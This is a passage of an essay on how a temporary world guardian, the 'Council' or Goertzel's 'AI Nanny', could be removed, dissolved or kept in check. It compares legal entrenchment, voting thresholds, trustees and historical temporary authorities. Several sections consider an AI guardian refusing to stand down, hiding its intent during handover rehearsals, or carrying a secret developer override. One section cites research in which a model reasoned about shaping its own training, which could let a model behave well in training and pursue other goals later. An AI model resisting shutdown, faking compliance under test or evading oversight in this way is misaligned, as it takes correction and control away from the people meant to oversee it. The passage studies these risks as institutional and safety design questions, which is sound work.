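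Hart also imagines a law that sets a minimum wage for engineers and makes any later law on their pay depend on the consent of their union. Formally, this changes only Parliament's procedure, but it lets the union block any change to the rule indefinitely. The Council's charter could create the same problem if abolition took effect only once the Council had certified that no launch was imminent. Many delegates would probably see that requirement as a sensible safety check, but it would let the Council veto its own abolition.

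### Law as what people accept

Suber goes further than Hart and argues in *Conclusions and Explorations* that nobody can make a law absolutely permanent, because law gets its authority from acceptance by the people and officials who live under it. He compares a "permanent" law to a contract with a clause forbidding cancellation, which the parties can still cancel because only their agreement made it binding. If people and officials came to accept that the states could abolish a "permanent" Council, the states would have that right. He thinks this holds even if people had first surrendered their power to a military or priestly caste under overwhelming force.

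Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes an untidy example from New Mexico. Under the state's constitution, only a convention can change one section of the amendment clause. In 1964 an ordinary amendment to a different article limited what the legislature could do in even-numbered years, and the attorney general ruled that this had changed the protected section too. His successor denied that the section had changed, but agreed that the legislature could not propose constitutional amendments in even-numbered years. The legislature proposed eight in 1970 anyway, and the successor doubted that a court would strike them down once voters had approved them.

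This could partly reassure the Council's critics, but the Council might benefit from the same tolerance. If it missed a deadline for holding an abolition vote and hardly anyone objected, the states could gradually lose their right to abolish it.

On Suber's view, a Council that refused to accept its abolition would be unlawful, but it would still have its forces. Hart observes that human beings are never physically or psychologically unable to repudiate a rule, so human soldiers might desert a Council that everyone else regarded as abolished. An AGI that enforced the charter would stand down only if its designers had made it recognise a valid abolition vote. If it reasoned about law as Ross did, it might conclude that no abolition vote could be valid.

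### If abolition is exempt from the veto

Suppose the founders explicitly bar the Council from blocking its own abolition. Abolition requires the votes of two-thirds of the 190 states, so 127 states can abolish the Council and 64 can prevent it.

A company that wants to launch probes can lobby to abolish the Council instead of persuading it, then launch once the Council is gone, so the Council's protection is only as strong as the abolition vote. The design moves the irreversible decision from the founders to whichever 127 states vote to end the Council. If any single launch needed approval from 180 states, builders would pursue abolition because it would be easier. Abolition is also more dangerous, since it permits every launch and every uncorrectable AI at once. The states could remove this incentive by making it no harder to license one act than to abolish the Council.

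Getting 127 votes may be easier than it sounds, because the 127 smallest states together have less than a tenth of the world's people today. The 64 smallest, enough to keep the Council in place, have about 1%. A builder who stood to gain a galaxy could make generous promises to many small governments, and so could a Council that wanted to survive. So even under a two-thirds rule, a small minority could prolong the regime, as Hanson worries. The charter could also require support for abolition from states with most of the world's population, but then a few large countries could block it.

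How often the states vote also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state has an independent 60% chance of voting for abolition, which gives a motion about a 3% chance of passing. If the states vote every year, the chance that at least one motion passes within 50 years is about 80%, and a builder needs only one to pass. Voting every 25 years would reduce the chance to about 6%, but it could also keep a bad Council in place for decades.

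British judges have considered a similar way around a veto. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the House of Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them, but kept the veto over bills extending the life of a Parliament beyond five years. *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), a fox-hunting case heard by the House of Lords as the country's highest court, raised the question of whether the Commons could pass a bill without the Lords' consent to delete this exception, then pass another to extend their own term. According to a UK Parliament library note, Lord Bingham thought they could, though he considered the point academic. Lord Nicholls disagreed, reasoning that if the Act bars the Commons from doing this in one step, it implicitly bars them from doing it in two. Lords Hope and Carswell agreed with Nicholls.

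Abolishing the Council in order to launch probes is much the same manoeuvre. Bingham's reasoning would favour allowing it, while Nicholls's would favour reading the ban on launches as also banning abolition for the sake of a launch. Nicholls's approach seems closer to what the founders would want. But someone would have to decide why 127 states had voted for abolition, and their reasons might differ. Perhaps 40 hope to launch probes and the other 87 are tired of the Council bullying them.

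### If the Council may veto its abolition

If the Council gets to judge why states voted to abolish it, it can make itself permanent. It only has to find that some of its opponents want a launch, which will nearly always be true among 127 states. Even an honest Council could easily reach that conclusion, because it already has good reason to treat an attack on itself as preparation for a launch.

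The same reasoning would justify blocking far more than abolition. Cutting the Council's budget, electing a president who wants to expel its inspectors, or publishing a persuasive book about settling the stars would also make a launch more likely. If the Council is allowed to block anything that makes an irreversible act more likely, it could block much of the long reflection.

Hart describes "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. In ordinary cricket the scorer's rulings are also final, but players can recognise a wrong one, and the game can survive a few of them. If the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket. A Council with the last word on its own mandate could likewise become a different body without anyone amending the charter.

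The founders could limit the veto to acts that are irreversible in themselves, so that the guardian could not block budgets, elections or books. But then it could not block its own abolition either, and 127 states could still make a launch possible by abolishing it.

Alternatively, an independent court could decide whether an abolition vote was really a step towards a launch. Both the builders and the Council would then have good reason to influence the judges. Hart notes that courts sometimes settle new questions about a legal system's most basic rules, and gain the authority to do so only afterwards, if people accept the result. He also thinks some questions may divide a society too deeply for any court to settle. Abolishing the Council could well be one of them if half the world thought it meant freedom and the other half expected a catastrophe.

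### The strength to remove a guardian

If the Council ignored a valid vote, the states might have to remove it by force. A single state strong enough to do this could also defy the Council and launch probes. The founders might avoid this problem by making the Council stronger than any alliance likely to attempt a launch, but weaker than the rest of the world combined.

Let the total military strength of the member states be 1, and let *a* be the share belonging to the strongest alliance that might attempt a launch. The Council's strength, *g*, has to be greater than *a*. The other states have 1 − *a* between them, and suppose that a fraction *f* of this would join an effort to remove the Council. They can succeed without the dangerous alliance only if

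*a* < *g* < *f*(1 − *a*)

A suitable *g* exists only if *a* is less than *f*/(1 + *f*). If all the other states would take part, the dangerous alliance can have up to half of the members' total strength. If only half of their strength would take part, the limit is a third, and if only a third would, it is a quarter. Real wars are less predictable than this, but the calculation shows the problem with one dominant country. If it had more than half of the total strength, the founders would have to choose between a Council too weak to restrain it and a Council that nobody else could remove. MacAskill forecasts that rapid AI progress would probably produce a dominant country or alliance, which would make it harder to keep the Council revocable.

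The states with enough votes to abolish the Council may also lack the military strength to remove it. The 127 smallest states could lawfully abolish it but have no means of removing it. A few great powers might be able to remove it by force without any vote.

Whoever revokes the Council's power might not need an army. The Council's machines could require a secret code to keep running, and a small group of trustees could be allowed to cancel the code. The trustees could disarm the Council but would have no forces to launch anything themselves. However, without an army they would be easy to threaten. A builder who controlled them could have them disarm the Council on the day of a launch, so someone would have to protect them.

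### Who guards the trustees?

If the Council protects the trustees, it can also prevent them from cancelling the code. If the states create a second force to protect the trustees, that force could take control of them, and someone would need the power to remove it too.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians* (2007), begins with two ancient views of this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put an untrustworthy wife under guard, because nobody could trust the guards either. Plato thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007) reports that Hurwicz's theory included "interveners", people who act altruistically. A chain of revokers could end with such people, but the founders would have to identify them, and someone would have to keep finding equally good successors for centuries.

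In *The Dilemma*, Suber finds a similar regress in law. Either the rules for changing laws apply to themselves, or changing them takes a higher set of rules, which needs a still higher set. Lawyers can stop the regress by accepting self-amendment. Letting the trustees supervise themselves would be much riskier, because they could disarm the world's only guardian.

A finite chain of overseers can still help. If each body has an independent 10% chance of going bad, the chance that both the Council and its overseer do is 1%, and with a second overseer, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But this is reassuring only if the overseers cannot do much harm themselves. If the highest overseer can dismiss everybody below it, a builder has to capture only that one, and its chance of going bad is still 10% however many layers are below it.

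The founders could avoid having anyone at the top by making the Council and the states check each other. As long as the Council's strength stayed within the limits calculated above, it would restrain any small alliance of states, and the states together could remove it. Each state would then have to keep paying for forces it hoped never to use, and would be tempted to leave the expense to its neighbours.

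### Notice before abolition takes effect

A long notice period would prevent the company whose probes are already on the pad from launching them right after the vote for abolition. If abolition took effect ten years later, the Council would keep blocking launches until then, and the states could change their minds.

A notice period would work better if it ended with a second vote, which would block most majorities that arose by chance but let through most that reflected lasting support. In the earlier example, where each state has a 60% chance of supporting abolition, the chance of winning two independent votes is about 0.1%. If the states hold a first vote every year for 50 years, requiring a second vote lowers the chance that any of them leads to abolition from about 80% to 5%. If each state's chance of supporting abolition rises to 70%, the chance of winning one vote is about 85%, and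 the chance of winning both is about 72%.

The states would also have to protect the notice period itself. The 1911 Act let the Lords delay most bills for two years. In 1949 the Commons used the Act to cut the delay to one year without the Lords' consent, and all nine judges in the fox-hunting case held this valid. If the Council's charter worked the same way, 127 states could shorten the notice period to a day and abolish the Council the day after. To prevent this, the states should make any change to the notice period wait ten years too.

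Even a well-protected notice period has serious drawbacks. Builders would know when the Council's power would end, and each would want to be the first to launch after that. And if the states were abolishing the Council because it had become cruel or corrupt, it would remain in charge for another ten years with very little to lose.

### Replacement instead of abolition

Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. A similar rule would let the states dismiss the Council only when another guardian was ready to take over. The world would never be without a guardian, and builders would gain nothing from replacing one strict guardian with another. The founders could therefore accept a lower threshold for dismissal, perhaps a simple majority of 96 states.

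The builders' allies might still try to install a guardian that approved everything. Someone would have to check that the new guardian was genuine, and if the Council did the checking, it could reject every candidate. The outgoing Council would also have to hand over its weapons, and would refuse if it was determined to stay.

Even if every handover went smoothly, the world would always have a guardian. Like the people in Ross's theory, the states could replace every authority but would always have to obey some successor. Replacement would make it easier to correct a bad Council, but guardianship itself would be permanent unless the founders had also set a date or condition for ending it. Without one, if people finished the long reflection and nearly all wanted to settle the stars, they would still need a guardian's permission.

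### Suspension

Suspending the Council, like abolishing it, could have irreversible consequences, because the states can restore its powers later but cannot recall a probe that someone launches in the meantime. A one-week suspension every year for 50 years would leave the world unguarded for almost a year in total, and if the dates were public, builders could schedule launches for those weeks.

Suspending only some of the Council's powers would be safer. For example, the states could stop it from recruiting or from vetoing genetic treatments while it kept guarding launch sites. They could also send the Council's forces back to barracks for a week and guard the sites with their own. Such drills would show whether the states could still guard the sites themselves and whether the Council's commanders would stand down when told to.

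As in the earlier stages, a Council that planned to keep power would probably behave well during the drills. If it refused to take part, it might already believe it could defeat the states.

### Revokers who can act only together

The trustees would be harder to capture if no single trustee could disarm the Council. Suppose there are five, in different countries, and builders have an independent 10% chance of corrupting each one. Suppose also that if the Council goes bad, it has an independent 20% chance of frightening each trustee into doing nothing. The table shows the chance of each kind of failure, depending on how many trustees must agree to disarm the Council.

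| Trustees who must agree | Builders succeed in disarming a good Council | Trustees fail to disarm a bad Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three trustees keeps both risks fairly low. States that feared a permanent bad Council more than a launch might reasonably choose two.

These figures depend heavily on the trustees being independent. A popular movement for settling the stars might win over several at once, and a Council with inspectors everywhere could find and threaten all five. If one government secretly controlled three of them, it could disarm the Council whenever it liked. Choosing trustees from rival states would make such a conspiracy less likely. But rivals might take years to agree that the Council had gone bad, and the Council's engineers could use that time to rebuild the machines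 to work without the code.

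## Can a guardian be committed in advance to dissolve itself?

The founders could also use *pre-committed dissolution*, in which the act that creates the Council also fixes how it will end, by a date, a condition or a default. The Council would not yet have any power to object. Nobody would later have to organise 127 states against an armed Council, because its authority would expire anyway. States that dislike the idea of a guardian might also be more willing to accept a temporary one.

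### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described the best-known guardian of this kind. He wanted to hold off the Singularity, a rapid climb to far-superhuman intelligence in which each generation of AI builds a cleverer one, until people knew how to make it turn out well. His Nanny is an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It watches the world through surveillance systems and controls a vast number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its makers program it to:

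- keep its original goals
- avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence
- cede control of the world, within 200 years, to a more intelligent AI
- help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of the things people need
- stop anyone developing technology that would threaten its other goals
- avoid acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- listen with an open mind when thoughtful people think it has misread its goals

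Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. He considers permanent or very long restraints on technology undesirable, though he admits that his figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary. But the time limit is optional. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity "eternally". LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI* likewise says that a Nanny could end after a set time, under set conditions, or never. A temporary Nanny and a permanent one would be almost the same machine, since they would differ in only one of seven goals.

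The Nanny has much wider duties than the Council, which does not try to cure people. When the Nanny retires, it passes control to a stronger machine that probably nobody could correct, rather than back to the people it has guarded. The Council exists to block this kind of act. The plan therefore schedules an irreversible act for year 200 and depends on people having learned enough by then to get it right.

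On Goertzel's reading of the time limit, people could lengthen the Nanny's term but not shorten it. The phrase "within 200 years" seems to allow a handover in year 20 if a safe successor is ready, but he says people would have to wait another 180 years. He doesn't mind this because life under a good Nanny should be pleasant. If the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again for a couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control.

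He also imagines a critic asking what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to fix. His entire answer is "Oops." He thinks the plan may still be better than the alternatives, and it may be, but a promise to leave in 200 years doesn't help people who discover in the first year that they built the wrong guardian.

### Objections to the Nanny

Althaus (2011) posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, where the commenter jimrandomh noticed that two of the Nanny's goals conflict. The Nanny has to prevent threatening technologies, but it also has to hand over to a more intelligent AI, which is itself a threatening technology and couldn't be prepared without research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, suggested reading the first goal more narrowly, so that the Nanny would probably stop only "unauthorized/unsupervised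 advancement".

Shulman's reading removes the conflict, since researchers could work on a successor under licence, but somebody has to issue the licences. If the Nanny does, it controls which successors people may develop and how fast, and it could honestly judge every candidate too dangerous. If a human committee does, a group that wants to rule the world after year 200 could try to take control of the committee long before then.

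The same commenter called the Nanny's openness to correction a security hole. It is very hard to build a system that accepts corrections that improve its interpretation of its goals but rejects those that worsen it. A persuasive group might convince the Nanny that the 200 years start only when disease has disappeared, or that the group's own AI is the rightful successor. The commenter thought the Nanny might safely take advice from a few exceptionally good thinkers, if they could keep their sanity and values through very long lives. The founders would have to find such people, just as they would have to find honest trustees for a revocable Council.

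Asking the majority may not help much either. Whether people object to an act depends partly on how someone presents it, and the Nanny would be much better at this than people are. It could divide an extension of its term into harmless-looking pieces. After two centuries of good service, people might also trust it too much to object to anything.

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, distrusted temporary measures in general. Sir Robert Peel's government introduced Britain's present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Parliament could let it lapse, but a government that depends on the revenue is very unlikely to do so. The states could come to depend on a guardian in the same way.

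Some critics think the Nanny would be pointless even if it dissolved itself on schedule. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that building a safe Nanny requires solving most or all of the problems in building a "Friendly AI", one that reliably acts on human values. If they are right, anyone able to build the Nanny could immediately build a good successor instead. Goertzel finds their argument implausible because a radically self-improving system has to keep its goals through every change, whereas the Nanny would hardly change. Even if the two were equally hard to build, people might want time to decide what the successor should value.

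In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers worries that the Nanny would be obsolete by the time it was ready. It is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist by then. An enormous worldwide project might avoid this, but one breakaway group could still wreck it. Chalmers nevertheless thinks the idea deserves serious consideration. His worry also applies throughout the Nanny's term, because a guardian that may not improve itself quickly has to keep every rival below its own level for 200 years. A single failure would end its rule early, with no chosen successor.

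Finally, the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replies that the developers would have a reason not to try this, because people who suspected it would probably capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. With such an override, whoever held the password could cancel the Nanny's end date.

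### Four triggers

The Council could dissolve on a set date, as the Nanny does, or use one of three other triggers. The four triggers differ in who judges that it is time to dissolve and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Trigger | Example | Who judges it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The Council ends in year 200 | Anyone with a calendar | The Council ends |
| Condition | It ends when people have stopped changing their minds | Whoever measures this | The Council continues |
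| Vote | In year 100 the states vote on whether to end it | The states, and whoever counts the votes | The Council continues |
| Expiry by default | It ends every 25 years unless the states renew it | The states that would have to renew it | The Council ends |

### A date

A date leaves the least room for argument, but the founders have to be clear about what will happen when it comes. Suber's *Amendment by Sunset Clause* describes two dated provisions in the original US Constitution. Until 1808, nobody could amend the clauses that protected the importation of slaves and prohibited some taxes. After that, both clauses stayed in force but could be amended. A charter could similarly forbid the states to abolish the Council for 50 years and then allow them to, which is a much weaker promise than dissolution. A dated clause can also do the opposite, leaving a rule easy to change at first and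 entrenching it later.

Suber also finds a puzzle in any clause that repeals itself. Suppose the charter's last article voids the whole charter, including itself, from 1 January of year 200. If someone asks on 2 January whether the Council still has any authority, the obvious reply is to cite that article, but it is void too. In Suber's words, "the cat is gone but the grin lingers on". He thinks the puzzle is tolerable in law, because judges can follow what the drafters evidently meant and people can accept the result.

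Machines that enforced the charter literally might keep operating after midnight, since they would then have no valid instruction to stand down. The founders could avoid this by putting the end date in a separate treaty that remained in force after that date. The treaty should name somebody outside the Council to certify that the Council's term is over.

### A condition

A fixed date would dissolve the Council regardless of how the reflection is going. The founders could instead keep the Council until nearly everyone is confident of one moral view or of several compatible ones, or until people settle into different views that could coexist. Perhaps neither will ever happen, so it would be more practical to ask whether people are still changing their minds. As long as new evidence and other people's arguments continue to persuade them, the reflection is achieving something and the Council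 stays. The founders could also require answers to particular questions, such as how consciousness works, before the Council dissolves.

Suppose an institute asks a large panel every ten years whether they have changed their view on any major moral question, and the Council ends once fewer than 2% say yes. If the true figure has fallen to 1%, a group who liked the guarded world could keep the Council in place by always answering yes, even if they made up little more than 1% of the panel. Builders who wanted to end it early would find that much harder. If the true figure were 5%, they would need about 60% of the panel to answer no whether or not they had changed their views.

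The figure would be hard to interpret even if everyone answered honestly. People may stop changing their minds because they have thought everything through, because surveillance has made them timid, as Bostrom fears, or because their parents selected them for contentment. Someone would have to determine which of these had happened, and if the Council ran the institute, it would be judging whether to dissolve itself.

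A public event makes a better condition for dissolution because nobody has to measure it. According to Suber, New Jersey's constitution of 1776 had a clause that would have nullified the whole document if the colonies had reconciled with England, which everybody would have noticed. But the reconciliation never happened, and a guardian would be permanent if its condition were never met.

The founders would therefore need a fallback in case people neither agreed nor stopped arguing, which is perhaps the most likely outcome. They could agree in advance to divide the resources of space among groups by a formula, or to give control to whichever coalition won under a chosen voting system. Either rule would keep the reflection from going on forever. However, the founders would be deciding before the reflection who gets those resources if it fails, and a group that expected to do well under the rule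 would have little reason to compromise. The settlement might also need an enforcer once the Council was gone, since a builder unhappy with its share could launch first.

### A vote, or expiry unless the states renew

The states could commit themselves to a vote in year 100, whether or not the Council agreed. They would then have to decide whether ending the Council or continuing it required a two-thirds majority, because 64 of the 190 states could block whichever option required one.

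Expiry by default puts the burden on those who want the guardian to continue, but it achieves little if renewal is easy. Bruce Ackerman notes in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a state of emergency in Israel can last no more than a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it indefinitely. When he wrote, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its creation. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president alone decides how long emergency powers last.

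Ackerman proposes requiring larger and larger legislative majorities to extend a state of emergency after a terrorist attack. The government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months, 60% for another two, and 70% for two more. After that, every extension would need 80%.

Ackerman gives several reasons for this. Frequent votes would remind everyone that the powers were provisional and force a debate about whether the country still needed them. A majority party could not easily use an endless emergency to win elections, because it would need its opponents' consent. Ministers who knew they would soon need 70% or 80% of legislators' votes would use their powers more gently. And a cautious legislator could support the emergency twice, then vote against extending it again without looking weak. He thinks modern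 societies are too divided to sustain 80% support for long, unless devastating terrorist attacks continue.

If the Council's charter copied this with 25-year terms, the first renewal would take 96 votes, the second 114, the third 133 and every later one 152. From year 100, any 39 states could end the guardian, which would address Hanson's fear that a small minority could keep it forever. But a builder could then end the guardian by winning over only 39 small governments.

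Small changes in support would also greatly change the Council's chance of survival. If each state had an independent 85% chance of voting to renew, the Council would have about a 90% chance of lasting 200 years. At 80%, that would fall to about 9%, even though support would still be strong. Real states would influence one another, so a single scandal in the year before a vote might decide the outcome.

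The Council's officers might respond by governing more gently, as Ackerman hopes ministers would. They might also avoid blocking a launch by any country whose allies controlled 39 votes. Ackerman also expects governments to hide their mistakes, especially when they need more votes each time, so he would give the political minority control over information. The Council would then have to open its inspectors' files to the states most likely to vote no, including files on how to build the things it had blocked.

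The bigger difficulty is that Ackerman designed his scheme for dangers a country can survive. He argues that terrorism does not threaten the existence of a mature democracy, and that the greater risk is a government that stays too powerful afterwards. If emergency powers lapse too soon, legislators can grant them again after the next attack. The states could not recover that way after a probe launch. A Council that blocked every launch would also prevent the most vivid evidence that it was needed, so it might lose its 80% majority.

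### A firm end or a flexible one

All four triggers leave the founders with the same choice. If they let later generations extend the Council's term, someone may extend it forever. If they rule out extensions, the Council will dissolve even if the reflection is unfinished and its departure would be a disaster.

If AGI enforced a dissolution date, the founders could make it very firm, using the same methods that could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. In year 199, philosophers might be close to agreement on questions that had divided them for centuries, while inspectors reported that builders on three continents had probes ready to launch. Even if the states voted unanimously to keep the Council for another 20 years, its machines would shut down at the end of year 200. The founders would have made that decision two centuries earlier, when they knew less about the matter than anyone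 since, and nobody could correct it.

Setting a firm end date is therefore a second irreversible decision that the founders make when they create the guardian. It may be less dangerous than creating a permanent guardian, but they still have to make it before the reflection.

Suppose an unfinished reflection always has an even chance of finishing within the next 150 years. If the Council must dissolve after 200 years, there is about a 40% chance that protection ends before the reflection is finished. The world would also spend an average of about 70 years under a Council it no longer needs, because the reflection may finish well before the deadline. A 500-year deadline would reduce the chance of ending too early to about 10%, but raise the average time under an unnecessary Council to about 305 years.

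Suppose that losing protection too early leads to an irreversible disaster half the time. The firm 200-year date then carries a 20% risk of disaster. If a permanent guardian would be equally bad, the founders should allow extensions only if they think the chance of someone abusing them to make the Council permanent is below 20%, or below about 5% with the 500-year date. An extendable term is therefore most attractive when the original term is short, provided that the people who decide on extensions are still free to refuse.

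The founders could choose something in between, such as a 200-year term with at most two extensions of a century each. The guardian would still have to dissolve after 400 years at the latest, and on the same assumptions there would be about a 16% chance that the reflection was unfinished by then.

They could also phase the Council out. It might give up its veto over genetic treatments in year 150, its veto over AI in year 175 and its control of launch sites in year 200. If people handled the first freedom badly, they would have 25 years to prepare for the next. This would help with changes that build up slowly, such as the genetic choices of millions of parents, but not much with AI or probes, where people might not be able to recover from the first bad mistake.

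Any published dissolution date would set off the same race to launch as a notice period would. The founders could keep the date secret or choose it by lottery, but then somebody would have to know it or run the draw, and the public could not check whether the Council had stayed past its date.

### Trusting an AI to step down

An AI guardian might want to step down when its makers had told it to. Goertzel argues that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and he sees no reason why a machine designed around certain goals would grow greedy and abandon them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have no such competitors.

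That answer is weakest at the end of the term, because the successor that the Nanny's makers told it to accept would then be its equal or superior. The Nanny's other goals would also give it reasons to stay. If it doubted that the new AI would continue to prevent disease and involuntary death, keeping control could seem responsible.

Engineers would naturally want to rehearse the handover many times before giving an AI any real power, but recent evidence gives some reason to doubt what such rehearsals would prove. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a finding from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it sometimes considered that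 training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. This reasoning was unprompted, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

Judging from its reasoning, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training wouldn't change those goals, then pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behavior. They urge developers who find it to say so publicly.

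This does not show that GLM-5.3 would refuse to give up power, and the same habit could even help it step down. An AI that sincerely intended to step down in year 200 might protect that intention against anyone who tried to train it away. But an AI that was only pretending until then would also stand down in every rehearsal, as would a Council that planned to keep power.

### What outlasts the guardian

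The Council's legal authority could end overnight, but its cameras, weapons, files and staff would remain. The surveillance system is the most obvious danger. Any state that took it over would have what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. Dividing the system among rival states would prevent any one of them from taking over all of it, but each would then have a very effective way to watch its own people.

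The Council's files might be worse. Over 200 years it would have collected the plans of every probe launch and every uncorrectable AI it had stopped, along with notes on how the builders had tried to hide them. If it published these on its last day, or if one archivist sold them, that would help builders more than any company could alone. Burning the files would be safer, but historians and philosophers would lose much of the evidence about whether the Council had been right.

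Its soldiers and inspectors would also need new jobs. Nobody else would know as much about stopping a launch or getting one past an inspection. Governments that had relied on the Council for generations would have few experts of their own and would be eager to hire the Council's. If one country hired most of them and bought the equipment too, it could become a guardian without a treaty, a mandate or an end date.

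A Council run by AGI would be especially hard to remove because of the stored copies of the original. If there were 1,000 copies and a team had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Anyone who found a surviving copy would still need machines to run it on and forces for it to command, but they would already have the hardest part.

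Founders who feared a permanent guardian would want the states to destroy all of the Council's equipment, and would need inspectors to check that they had. Founders who feared that the reflection would be left unfinished would want someone to maintain the equipment so that the states could restart the Council in a crisis. The two groups could compromise by storing the equipment in a locked warehouse, but the states would then need to guard it.

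## What have real temporary authorities done when their time was up?

No reflection guardian has ever existed, so the only evidence about how one might leave comes from much weaker bodies. Five of these resemble the Council in some way: a board of lawmakers in ancient Rome, one-party rule in China, a foreign official in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a UN administration in East Timor, and the first managers of the world's communications satellites. None left by the date first set, and one is still in place.

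### Rome's second board of ten

According to the historian Livy, Rome suspended its ordinary government in 451 BC so that ten men could write down its laws. The plebeians, citizens outside the old noble families, had complained that magistrates applied unwritten law as they pleased. For one year the ten replaced the consuls, who headed the government, and the tribunes, who protected the plebeians. Nobody could appeal against their decisions.

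The ten produced ten tables of law, the assembly approved them, and the board left office on time. Then a rumour spread that two tables were missing, so the Romans elected a second board to finish the work. Appius Claudius, who had served on the first, presided over the election. His colleagues had given him that job because they thought nobody would dare to declare himself elected, but he did. The new board secretly swore to hold no more elections and to keep power permanently.

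By the end of their year, Rome's decemvirs had drafted the missing tables, which needed only the assembly's vote, but they did not call one. Their term ran out on 15 May 449 BC and they stayed. When the senate later pressed them to resign, they said they would go once the assembly had passed the laws. Their departure now depended on a vote that only they could call, instead of a date that anyone could check.

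They fell within months. Appius tried to seize a young woman, Verginia, by having one of his dependants claim her as a slave, and her father, a soldier, killed her to keep her from him. The army deserted its commanders and withdrew with many of the plebeians to a hill outside the city, leaving the ten with nobody to enforce their orders. After they resigned, Appius and one colleague died in prison and the other eight went into exile. Rome restored the consuls and tribunes, and made it lawful to kill anyone who created another office whose decisions could not be appealed.

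Livy wrote more than 400 years later, and many modern historians doubt that the second board existed. Verginia's story also closely resembles that of Lucretia, whose death, in the same tradition, led to the overthrow of the Roman kings. The account is probably better evidence of what Romans feared from temporary power than of what happened in 449 BC.

### Political tutelage in China

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Kuomintang (KMT, the Chinese Nationalist Party), expected China to reach democracy in three stages. The army would unify the country, the party would then train people to govern themselves, and a constitution would follow. He called the middle stage "political tutelage".

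Sun Yat-sen's 1924 programme set conditions for ending tutelage. Each county had to take a census, survey its land, organise a police force, build roads, and teach its citizens to elect and recall officials and vote on laws. Once more than half of the provinces had self-government in every county, a national assembly would adopt a constitution. The government would resign three months after the election that followed.

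Sun died in 1925. The KMT took Beijing in 1928, began tutelage that October and gave its own party congress the powers of a national assembly. In 1929 its leaders set the length of tutelage at six years, so it should have ended in 1935.

By then hardly any county met Sun's conditions. The party both trained people for self-government and judged whether they were ready, and it would lose its monopoly on power if it found that they were. The philosopher Hu Shih had objected in 1929 that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, and that officials needed training in obeying a constitution as much as the public did.

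The government published a draft constitution in May 1936 and called an assembly for November, then postponed it for a year because the elections were unfinished. Japan invaded in July 1937. A war on that scale is a good reason to delay an election, but tutelage was already more than a year past its deadline. An assembly boycotted by the Communists adopted a constitution in December 1946. It took effect a year later, 12 years behind schedule.

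Temporary rule in effect continued even after that. In April 1948 the National Assembly added "Temporary Provisions" to the constitution that freed the president from several of its limits during the civil war, and it was supposed to review them by the end of 1950. The KMT lost the mainland in 1949 and governed Taiwan under martial law until 1987. The provisions lasted until 1991. Most members of the legislature had won their seats on the mainland in 1948 and kept them for more than 40 years, because nobody could hold new elections in the places they represented.

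Tutelage formally ended in 1947. At each stage of building the Council, its founders would ask who could still remove it. By that test, tutelage ended much later, because Taiwan's voters could not replace the whole legislature until 1992.

### The High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina

The agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 left the country with two largely self-governing parts, the Federation and Republika Srpska. It also created a High Representative, a foreign official to coordinate the civilian side of the peace. The Office of the High Representative (OHR) is still open almost 31 years later.

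The *Agreement on Civilian Implementation*, the founding text of the Office of the High Representative (OHR), has no end date and no procedure for closing the office. It gives the High Representative the final say within Bosnia and Herzegovina on what the text means, but no authority over the international military force.

The office became much stronger before anyone set a date for its end. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that supervises the settlement, met in Bonn. According to OHR, the council asked the High Representative to remove officials who violated the peace agreement, and to impose laws if the country's legislatures failed to pass them. The office used these powers on 16 December to impose a law on citizenship, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, a University of Notre Dame record.

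The PIC Steering Board, the smaller group that directs the Peace Implementation Council, set a closing date in its communiqué *Towards Ownership* (2006). The High Representative's office was to start preparing immediately to close on 30 June 2007, but the Board would first review the situation in Bosnia and the region. At that review, in February 2007, the Board worked from the High Representative's own assessment and decided not to confirm the closure. The Board's *Maintaining Progress* (2007) set a new target of 30 June 2008, though Russia did not join the consensus.

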